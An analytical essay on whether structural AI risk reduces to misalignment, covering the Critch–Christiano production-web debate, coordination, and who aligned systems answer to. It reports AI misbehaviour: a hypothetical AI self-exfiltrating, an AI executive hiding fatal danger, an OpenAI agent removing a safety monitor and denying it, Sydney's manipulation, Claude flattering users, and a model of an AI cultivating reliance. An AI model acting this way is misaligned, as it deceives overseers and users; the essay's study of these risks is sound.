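Clarke later doubted that the vocabulary was useful, writing in reply to a commenter that it mostly added a confusing abstraction. In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three. One could call a risk structural when it is mostly due to incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. These doubts leave the idea of joint causes intact, and Clarke arguably stated it more simply in the reply.

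Researchers who sort AI risks into groups often acknowledge that the groups overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this warning about its own division of risks by whether humans, AI systems or complex interactions are primarily responsible. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are not a strict classification. For example, if a misaligned AI system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers, they would expect to need remedies for both misalignment and misuse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant called systems of many interacting AI agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk.

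### Two descriptions or two causes

Critch's comparison with chemistry and biology shows that his two accounts of the production web, one about the companies' behaviour and one about competitive pressure, can both be true. But it does little to show that structure is a separate cause. Many scientists think living things are nothing more than their chemistry, so someone could accept the comparison and still believe that structural risk is nothing more than misalignment.

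A shorter story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* separates the causes better. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. A detection system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another, human officers follow their instructions after receiving a false report. Critch accepts that this is an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the false alarm is deadly only because the countries deter each other with threats of annihilation and have no way to de-escalate, so diplomats could also reduce the risk by changing the relationship between the countries.

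Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that a single outcome can require both a misaligned AI and a person willing to misuse it. In Grace's example, Bob is considering an AI system that will make his business thrive. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a disaster. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many 21st-century businesses successful. This outcome may also have been an accident on the part of the legislators or manufacturers who left the decision to people like Bob.

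Rohin Shah made a similar judgment about the two main stories of 2021. Critch had presented his mostly as a failure of coordination and Christiano had presented his as a failure of alignment, but Shah thought neither story would remain very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed. Shah's judgment supports the idea of joint causes better than the comparison with chemistry does, because he treats alignment and coordination as problems that people could fix separately. But because the stories are fiction, his judgment can't establish how often real catastrophes would need both failures.

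### How both sides can be right about their remedies

The invented figures below give the risk of a catastrophe in each of four situations.

| | Coordination unsolved | Coordination solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved | 20% | 3% |
| Alignment solved | 2% | 1% |

Solving alignment alone would remove 18 of the 20 percentage points of risk (90 per cent), and solving coordination alone would remove 17 (85 per cent). These figures add up to 35 points, but solving both problems would remove only 19. Most of these catastrophes need both failures, so either solution would prevent them and both figures count them.

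The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, removes the double counting. It averages each remedy's effect over all the orders in which the remedies could arrive. Alignment removes 18 points if it comes first but only 2 if it comes after coordination, which has already cut the risk to 3 per cent, so its average is 10. Coordination removes 17 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is 9. The two averages add up to 19, the full fall from 20 per cent to 1.

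With these figures, solving alignment would be nearly sufficient to remove the risk, but that does not mean the risk reduces to misalignment. Solving coordination would also be nearly sufficient, so the same reasoning would reduce the risk to poor coordination. Similarly, removing oxygen puts out a fire, but oxygen alone did not cause it. A defender of reduction needs a further argument, such as Christiano's claim that particular decisions in the production web are disloyal, and even that would show only that misalignment was one of the causes.

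Even if the two sides agreed on wording, they would still disagree about the figures. Christiano and Shulman expect loyal AI to prevent the production web, so for that catastrophe they might accept something like the 2 per cent in the table. Critch thinks loyal systems could still cause it together. Suppose the risk after solving alignment alone were 15 per cent and the other figures stayed the same. Alignment would then remove 5 points if it came first and 2 if it came second, averaging 3.5. Coordination would remove 17 or 14, averaging 15.5. Whether the risk after solving alignment alone is closer to 2 or 15 per cent depends on how AI systems and their owners would behave.

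The averages also don't show which problem a funder should work on. Using the original table, suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of solving alignment and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of solving coordination. Raising the chance for alignment by 10 points would lower the overall risk by about 1.5 points, while raising the chance for coordination by 10 points would lower it by about 0.6. If the starting chances were reversed, coordination would be the better investment, lowering the risk by about 1.4 points compared with 0.7 for alignment. Progress on either problem is worth more when the other is likely to remain unsolved. This comparison assumes that a 10-point improvement costs the same in both fields, which is unlikely.

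Shah guessed that for any particular person, the choice between the two fields matters less than which one interests them more. Critch welcomed this and said he had never meant that people shouldn't work on alignment, only that it was not the only way to reduce existential risk from AI and that almost everyone concerned about the risk was working on it. Christiano pointed out that Critch had earlier argued against some researchers working on alignment, but said that he himself was not really claiming alignment was the most important problem. The three therefore disagreed less about priorities than their stories suggest.

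### Dropping the line between misuse and misalignment

Critics of structural explanations often look for either a misaligned system or a person to blame. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued that the line between misuse and misalignment is not very useful. As AI systems become agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to do something harmful on its own. After that instruction, it may behave much like a system that chose the harmful goal itself.

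Ngo thinks much of the technical work is the same too. Companies can use much of the same equipment to watch for dangerous behaviour by AI systems and by users. A system that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue its own goals resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour. An AI system that secretly messages another to make it misbehave poses a similar problem to a person who writes a prompt to get round an AI system's safeguards.

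Ngo considers it more important for governments to know who has the dangerous system. If terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, there is a case for restricting openly available models. If the main danger is a state's weapons programme, open models might help everyone else defend themselves, since the state will have powerful AI anyway. Misaligned AI on one isolated server is likewise a different problem from misaligned AI throughout a major army. Ngo therefore suggests looking for a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. He says people outside the group usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

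The distinction is still worth keeping for some purposes. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they need, and they think malicious people and malicious AI need significantly different ones. A company can refuse to give an untrustworthy customer access to a dangerous model, but that does not help if the model itself is untrustworthy. Preventing misuse and preventing misalignment may also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse, though they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Until such methods are available, someone choosing between methods needs to know which of the two dangers each one affects.

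Ngo's proposal also covers only part of the dispute over structural risk. It deals with misaligned coalitions, which try to seize power. But in the production web the boards want only to keep their customers, and firms can be caught in a race they would all prefer to stop without any of them seeking power. His argument makes it less important to decide whether a machine or its owner is at fault, but it does not show that one of them must be.

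### Why the perspective matters for policy

Even if the structural perspective applies to every risk, it can lead to a prediction when someone has to choose a policy. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, a regulator could have punished the engineers or required every company to keep such brakes on during tests. Punishing the engineers might have removed most of the danger if they were unusually careless. But if they were responding to competition and fear for their jobs, their replacements and engineers at other companies would have faced the same pressure. The structural explanation therefore predicts that replacing one team would leave the risk across the industry roughly the same, but that a common rule would reduce it. A regulator could start to test this by finding out whether other companies had made similar compromises.

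Punishment can also change incentives. If every company knows it will be liable for a crash, reckless decisions become less attractive to all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include legal liability among the ways to change structural pressures. A regulator can both hold the engineers responsible and change the conditions that encouraged them.

The choice is harder between countries, because no authority can impose a rule on all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former United States deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He thought his country would adopt them only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage. A defence ministry worried about accidents could spend money on making these weapons more reliable, or on inspection methods that let rivals verify a shared limit. More reliable weapons would cause fewer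 accidents but would not remove the pressure to hand decisions to machines, and might add to it by making the machines easier to trust.

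## What counts as an aligned system, and aligned to whom

Critch and Christiano agree about much of what the software in the production web does, but not about whether it is aligned. They disagree most sharply over the automated chief executive whose board, despite the system's warning, waives its meetings to keep pace with rivals. Critch calls the system highly but imperfectly aligned because it follows an instruction the board really gave and keeps the board content with each decision, given the competition. Christiano calls it misaligned because it knows it could serve the board much better and does not care.

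Critch never said how much the chief executive knows, and the verdict depends on that. The table compares three versions of the scenario, all of which end in the same disaster.

| What the chief executive does | Christiano's definition (is it trying to do what the board wants?) | Critch's scale | A standard that requires success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges what the board wants | Aligned but mistaken | High | Not aligned |
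| Sees the danger and explains it, and the board tells it to carry on | Aligned | High | Not aligned |
| Sees the danger and keeps quiet | Misaligned | Low | Not aligned |

Critch and Christiano disagree about which row the story belongs in, though they could agree about every row. Critch's system gives a warning, which suggests the second row, but it warns only that its decisions will be less accurate. Christiano assumes that the system also foresees the board's death and doesn't mention it, which puts the story in the third row.

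A reader of the exchange between Christiano and Critch suggested that they also had different kinds of checks in mind. If a few people could check a system properly in a couple of days, a system that went unchecked would be only slightly misaligned. If the check took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The reader guessed that Christiano expects checks to become harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but to take too much time in a competitive market. The difference matters for policy because a law requiring every company to run the checks would solve most of Critch's problem, but would do little if the checks no longer revealed much.

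### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch complained that Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no word. He prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because he expects researchers to find ways of making systems more aligned, not ways of guaranteeing perfect alignment. He also thinks it is unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost 0.

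The arithmetic is correct, and the result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Its meaning for a company depends on what the 0.9999 measures. Suppose it is the chance that the chief executive makes any one decision as the board would wish. The result is then the chance that the chief executive makes a million decisions without one mistake, which no board needs. On average, the chief executive would make 100 mistakes, and a large company can survive 100 bad contracts. Even if one mistake in a thousand were fatal to the company, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all million decisions.

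The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they all came from a single flaw, and the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having it, the system would have a 99.99 per cent chance of making a million good decisions. But if it did have the flaw, every decision might be bad, and so might every decision by other companies that had bought the same software.

Critch's figure fits his story better if 0.9999 is the share of the system's alignment that survives each decision, so that errors build up. After 10,000 decisions, 37 per cent would remain, and after 100,000, less than 0.01 per cent. If the board met with the system after every 1,000 decisions and fully realigned it, the system's alignment would never fall below about 90 per cent, but in the story the board has waived those meetings.

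A loyal system might also correct itself. If it repaired 1 per cent of the accumulated error with each decision, its alignment would settle at about 99 per cent. Critch had anticipated this reply. He doubted that a system could start very far from perfect alignment and still converge on it, and he thought convergence might depend on how the system's other stakeholders were bargaining.

Krueger gave an example that suits the multiplication better. An honest system tells its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and the owner accepts. If each aligned successor made the same offer and the owner accepted ten times, the last system would have about a 35 per cent chance of being aligned. Nobody could count on correcting the problem later, because a misaligned successor would have no reason to restore its predecessor's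 aims. The catastrophe would involve a misaligned system, but a loyal system would have built it with its owner's informed consent.

Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, though he thought alignment was too messy for a single number. He said the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned. Critch did not really deny this. He agreed to call his companies "misaligned" if Christiano preferred, and said their alignment with human values had gradually declined by the end. He attributed the decline to companies reaching agreements about simple goals, such as production, but not about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Both therefore accept that the machines end up misaligned, but they still disagree about whether failed bargaining is the cause.

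### When a faithful assistant leads its user to ruin

Steven Byrnes thinks it is invalid to argue that because nobody with a loyal and capable assistant would end up dead, anyone who does must have had a disloyal one. He also thinks Christiano relies on something like this argument.

Commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Byrnes proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system meant to satisfy people's preferences will not create wisdom that they lack. When a choice has a good and a bad consequence, what people want can depend on which one the assistant makes more vivid. When the good consequence comes now and the bad one later, an assistant may be unable to satisfy both their present and their future wishes. People may also want to keep a cherished belief, avoid causing trouble or not think too hard about something.

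Suppose a man tells his health assistant never to mention his drinking. The assistant complies, and he dies of liver disease. The assistant respected one of his real wishes but failed to serve another. A board that asked its chief executive for no forecasts beyond the next quarter would be in a similar position.

The obvious remedy is an assistant that gives more weight to the man's wish to stay alive than to his wish for silence. Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who had decided which of the man's preferences should count. He saw several difficulties. People who are not yet wise choose which AI to build and buy, and they may not want this kind. It is philosophically hard to decide which preferences deserve more weight. And an assistant designed to make people wiser is to some extent manipulating them, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them in control.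 Byrnes had an optimistic answer to each difficulty but found none of them convincing, and said he did not know what he thought overall.

Byrnes's argument does show that a bad outcome alone doesn't prove a system was misaligned. It is less effective against Christiano's test of the aligned firm, which examines particular decisions and the information the system had when it made them. An AI chief executive that hid a fatal danger without being told to would fail that test even if everyone survived by luck. Byrnes's argument applies when the owners asked for silence, or when their wishes were so confused that silence was a reasonable interpretation. His argument also doesn't show that everyone would be ruined. Another commenter replied that if only 1 per cent of people took good advice from AI, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but would not disappear.

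### People who disagree with themselves

*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) argues that people's confused wishes are a central part of the alignment problem, and that researchers usually leave them for later. Alignment is a relation between an AI system and a person or group, so it depends on what that person or group is like. Kulveit and Hadshar picture a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a procedure, such as a vote, that turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" might then mean what the procedure produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better procedure would produce.

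In one of their examples, you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work. It concludes that you would get more done if you stopped caring about your friends and family, and tries to make that happen. This follows your request at the expense of most of your goals. In another, you ask for a nice place to go on holiday with your partner. The assistant simulates years of your private reflection, concludes that you secretly want to separate, and books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. This serves what it takes to be your deeper goals at the expense of your request.

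Organisations have the same problem. When Microsoft's chatbot persona Sydney told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife, most people thought it was plainly misaligned. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but arguably also wanted a shocking story, which he got. Part of Microsoft probably wanted attention, while another part feared bad publicity. Kulveit and Hadshar claim only that all of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned on some reading of the word, not that Sydney was aligned.

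They also cite a theorem of Critch's about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's plan is efficient, meaning that no other plan would look better to one party without looking worse to another, then over time it must give priority to whichever party best predicts what it observes. For example, two factions on a board might start with equal weight. After each event, the machine multiplies each faction's weight by the probability that the faction had assigned to that event. If one faction always assigns a probability of 80 per cent to what happens and the other assigns 40 per cent, the first has twice the second's weight after one event and 1,024 times its weight after ten. Both could agree to this at the start, because each expects its own forecasts to be better. The machine follows the agreement throughout, and one faction ends up with almost no say.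 Kulveit and Hadshar find this solution "somewhat cruel".

One critic of Kulveit's view thought that conflicts like these need not threaten anyone's life, because people could tell their AI systems not to draw any conclusion from their values that involves killing them. This is a good reply about extinction, since few people have any part that wants to die, but it is weaker for a gradual loss of influence, which people might accept one convenient step at a time. Kulveit has said that current AI systems already extrapolate people's values a good deal, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

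### Definitions that settle the question in advance

If "aligned" means successfully doing what humanity would want after careful reflection, then no aligned system would help cause a disaster that humanity would regret. Every AI catastrophe would therefore involve a misaligned system, whatever the machines and their owners were like. Structural risk would reduce to misalignment by definition, and we could learn nothing from the reduction about preventing catastrophes.

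It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and define "aligned" too weakly. If it means carrying out the latest order from someone with authority, a system that detects its board suffocating and gives no warning is aligned as long as nobody ordered it to speak. Catastrophes with perfectly aligned systems are then easy to imagine, and the claim that all catastrophes involve misalignment is false by definition. This result is also uninformative, because alignment researchers are not trying to build that kind of system.

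Kulveit's definition is in between. It requires a system to do what the developer wants and approves of, and to settle conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that is "not egregiously bad". Davidson found this clarification useful but still disagreed. If AI settled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent person would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. His one reservation was that AI might settle them badly and hide it. So the dispute is partly about what would happen, since the two disagree even when they use the same definition.

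A useful definition of alignment has to classify a system as aligned or misaligned before the outcome is known. Christiano's definition does this fairly well, because it depends on whether a system takes actions that it can easily tell its operators would not want. A catastrophe in which no system had done so would count against the claim that misalignment is always involved. But the definition can't be applied without specifying who the operators are.

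### Institutions as principals

Kulveit rejects the usual answer, that AI will serve particular people. Companies, governments and other organisations develop and deploy most AI, and he thinks they serve human interests much less well than they appear to. AI loyal to these organisations could help them keep their power after people had lost theirs. Leaders could not easily prevent this if, as he holds, they mostly serve their institutions. A chief executive or prime minister receives money, status and some of the institution's power, and in return does what it needs, mostly without noticing the bargain.

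Kulveit was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had argued that the problem would not be existential if single-single alignment were solved. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI system with something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous. But he thought nearly all of the people in charge would be too shrewd to give away their own power like this. A company's official purpose is to benefit its shareholders, and they can vote for a change if they see that they are about to lose everything. If a few organisations did go astray, courts and other organisations could limit the damage. Greenblatt's argument does not require leaders to cooperate, only that each of them look after his or her own position. Davidson had raised a similar objection about government officials.

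Kulveit answered with an imaginary conversation in which someone asks a wise and harmless AI system about the future. It replies that society is gradually disempowering people and that only a massive reform of government would stop this. It then apologises that it can't advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it. It offers mental health advice instead. Every system in this conversation does its job, but for someone other than the person asking.

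The person in that conversation has no authority over the system, while Greenblatt had in mind people who do. His reply is strongest for a company with one dominant owner, who can change the software's instructions in an afternoon. It is weaker for a large democracy, where no one person is supposed to have that power. A small shareholder can't change anything without thousands of others. Where one person can redirect the AI, control probably stays with humans, but may be held by very few of them.

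This also affects who is to blame when an AI system faithfully serves a ministry that neglects the public. A critic can blame the minister if the minister could have changed the system's instructions. It is harder to say who is to blame if every official could only approve what the system proposed, and any who refused would have lost their jobs to someone who agreed.

### Whom deployed systems answer to

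Companies already have to write down whom their models should obey. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition has five main values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but it gives some people more authority than others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct its work within the limits that remain.

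The new edition also takes a position on Byrnes's problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility of regret and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. By this standard, a model that warned the drinker about his liver and then respected his choice would have behaved as its makers intended, even if he died.

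OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models should not pursue it on their own. If models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a vast scale. In one of the document's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without insisting that the user justify the business first.

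That is a reasonable way to treat one customer, and firm limits still forbid help with catastrophic harm. But structural risk can come from many lawful actions that each do a little damage to other people, and a model that follows this example would faithfully help with all of them. The October edition also lets users override the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets that change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

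The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives some support to Kulveit's claim that AI will serve institutions. It listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model but should help settle cases where the Spec is ambiguous. It has also limited how far its own interests may count by promising to optimise the model's answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

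The Spec also gives some support to Greenblatt and Davidson, because people at OpenAI could rewrite it when they wanted their models to behave differently. Changing the models is harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

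A system can't be fully aligned with two institutions that each want the final say. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and in early March he formally declared that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.

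The courts have disagreed about this. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August, after calling the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

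The government's supporters see Anthropic's limits as a kind of unreliability. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a technology the armed forces depend on. At the hearing, one appeals judge worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude refused a lawful order to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic could accurately call it aligned while the Pentagon could accurately call it misaligned.

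The dispute was about a contract, so it is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic trained Claude to do. It fits Kulveit's view that the principals of powerful AI are organisations. The Americans whom the Pentagon might have watched had an interest in the outcome, but had no say over the system and depended on a company to protect them. The dispute fits less well with his view that leaders mainly serve their institutions. Hegseth changed his department's policy on AI contracts in January and made his formal declaration by early March, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met him in person two days before the company refused. However, Kulveit's prediction is about organisations in which people no longer do most of the work, and people still do most of it in both of these.

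## Whether people warned of the danger would act together to stop it

If governments had loyal AI advisers, the leaders of the most powerful countries would learn of a catastrophe before it happened. Carl Shulman relied on this in his 2021 reply to Critch. He assumed only that each government's AI worked well enough not to lie blatantly to its own side about the extermination of humanity. Such an AI would tell the leaders that war or a lawless AI industry was likely to kill everyone, including them, and Shulman expected the leaders to prevent this.

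### A few powerful governments

Shulman was confident largely because so few governments would have to act. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Within a country, loyal advisers would help the government find and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow it. The main powers were also few enough to bargain with each other, and they could make large concessions and still stay ahead of smaller powers.

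He thought their motives would resemble those that have prevented nuclear war, not those that have slowed action on climate change. A leader who starts a nuclear war is likely to die in it, whereas much of the damage from delaying climate action falls on other people. Another participant in the discussion thought the many nuclear near misses supported this comparison, because they suggest that something restrains leaders from going to war. But the near misses also show that leaders keep running the risk even when they know the danger.

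Shulman acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them. He also said that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even if both had aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. If they did, the leaders' recklessness would have caused the disaster despite aligned AI, so the sufficiency claim would be false, though the possibility claim would still hold.

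Greenblatt relies on leaders' self-interest rather than their cooperation. He expects leaders to ask their AI systems how a proposed way of running a company or government would affect them, and to choose something else if they learn that it would leave no human in power. They could still let AI make nearly every decision, since what matters to Greenblatt is who gets to spend the profits. He acknowledges that problems that need coordination might be different. In principle, everyone could seek power and end up with almost none because each person's efforts damaged everyone else's position. He does not see a plausible case in which this would happen once alignment is solved.

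In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson does expect leaders to cooperate, because there are few of them and they would probably face the same choice repeatedly. These conditions could make an agreement stable, as in the repeated ten-firm game. He adds that a gradual loss of control would give people time to see what was going wrong and respond with better information than anyone has today. A slow process also leaves more rounds in which to punish cheating. But his scenarios include countries that won't let each other inspect their AI, so cheating could go undetected and unpunished.

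### Why leaders might hear the warning and carry on

Krueger thinks that asking for advice takes too long. Once an AI system can simulate a meeting of humans in seconds, he says, it will be "organizational suicide" to spend hours or weeks on a real one. Greenblatt replied that he had never expected people to approve each decision, only to ask for advice at some point. This answers much of the objection, because a board that can't discuss 10,000 decisions a day can still spend an afternoon each quarter asking where they are leading. The company would lose more if the answer was that it should slow down.

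Krueger also expects competition to affect who leads, because leaders who refuse to hand over decisions to AI will struggle to stay in office. Those who care most about their immediate political survival will replace them, and will feel powerful even as they give their power away. He thinks beliefs that justify handing power to AI will also spread. A truthful warning would then reach leaders who had risen partly because they ignored such warnings.

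Greenblatt answers that these people want power too and will vote to keep it. The disagreement is partly about how far ahead these people look. A minister who expects to leave office in four years may accept a system that takes over in twenty. Davidson thinks AI may make people more careful by lengthening their lives so much that they would live to see the results.

The warning might also come too early to seem urgent. Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group that cares more about efficient business grows so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. The group makes A more productive, and eventually A threatens B. By then A's leaders have little power over the group, and B lets a similar group develop to keep up. A good adviser might have predicted all this, but while the leaders could still easily have acted,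 it would have been asking them to give up a present advantage to avoid a distant danger.

Shulman expects advisers to forecast well. One commenter imagined loyal military systems that misjudge the risk of war, and leaders who trust them because the systems are good at other things. Shulman doubted that anyone would give such incompetent systems complete and irreversible control. He accepted that failed bargaining could lead to mutual destruction, but said the AI should be able to give the probability in advance. Davidson finds it less plausible that advisers would fail to warn people about a future in which everyone dies than about one that is much worse than it could have been.

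Even leaders who believe a warning may need nearly everyone else to believe it too in order to stop the danger. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter imagined that half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against a race to the bottom, but the race continues because the other half think the idea is stupid. In the four-firm race used earlier to test for negligence, the expected harm falls only from 100 to 90 if two firms hold back. The problem is less serious if those who sign can force the rest to comply. The United States could probably compel a small country to join, but not China.

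Leaders who all want a treaty still have to agree on its terms. Krueger observed that cooperation usually produces gains with no clearly correct way to divide them. Suppose a slowdown is worth 100 to two countries together, and they get nothing without a deal. Both would gain from an even split or a 70-30 split. If each expects the other to give way and holds out for 70, they get nothing. A truthful adviser can tell its government what it would lose without a deal, but not which division is right. Whether AI agents would bargain better than people is a separate question. Davidson adds that hatred can prevent a deal that seems good for both sides, citing Israel and Palestine, and Russia and Ukraine.

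Some advisers might not be free to help bring about the changes they recommend. Kulveit's imaginary assistant recommends massive government reform but refuses to advise on destabilising the government. This refusal would hinder citizens more than heads of government, who can propose reforms legally.

One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded to Davidson that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. Byrnes's idea that AI will not create wisdom its users lack is one possible answer. Knowing what is happening also may not be enough. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wiblin that the English aristocrats who lost out in the Industrial Revolution could see it happening. But they faced a loss of position, not death, so their case is better evidence about disempowerment than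 about extinction.

### How people use AI advice now

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of AI advice in this debate, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over actions that depend on their own values.

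One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three risks. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale.

Only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two risks were less common. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. The AI most often flattered users by confirming false beliefs they already held, including that government agencies were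 persecuting them, and seldom invented new ones.

These ratings measure a conversation's potential for harm. Signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written, were rarer. For false beliefs, they appeared in about 1 conversation in 2,100. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

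The most important finding for the adviser argument is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. In a separate test, a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes ranked the more disempowering answer higher.

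Unlike these users, a president has intelligence agencies, human staff and political opponents who may contradict the AI. The study gives no rate for politicians, though it cites a report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Shulman assumed that the advisers would be truthful, so the study doesn't contradict him directly, but it gives a reason to doubt that people would choose truthful advisers. If leaders judge advice as these users did, they may replace an AI that warns them with one that agrees with them.

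The danger could also grow over a long relationship. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) modelled an AI system that can only give advice. In each round, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done without it. The probability that they follow it measures their reliance on the AI. The AI tries to win approval, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance.

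In Oberman's example, the answer that builds reliance immediately lowers the AI's approval by 0.1. If the person starts with no reliance, this answer raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the AI's approval in every later round. The AI values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If the relationship lasts 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round adds only about 0.097 of discounted approval over the other 14, so the AI gives the helpful answer. If it lasts 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102, which makes building reliance worthwhile. With no limit on the relationship, the AI's best policy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then stop.

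An inspector who reads the messages one at a time could miss this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Oberman considers two safeguards. A fixed limit on the AI's influence also limits how much control the person can lose over future choices, but the AI may still have a reason to build reliance up to that limit. Erasing its memory often enough removes that reason. Neither safeguard undoes decisions that have already gone wrong.

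A government's AI adviser would be most useful if it remembered years of work, and in this model a long memory makes building reliance worthwhile. An election might replace the leader but leave the same AI advising the same officials. But the model has only one adviser, while a head of state can consult several and compare their answers. It also has no data on how quickly real people come to rely on AI. Its AI seeks approval, whereas Shulman's aims to help. Oberman says the guarantee from a limit on influence applies to one relationship, not a whole society, because the people enforcing the limit would be using AI too.

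### Resistance from everyone else

People other than leaders might also try to stop a gradual catastrophe. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their account, each change makes the next more likely, whereas Jedlička expects some changes to provoke people into reversing them.

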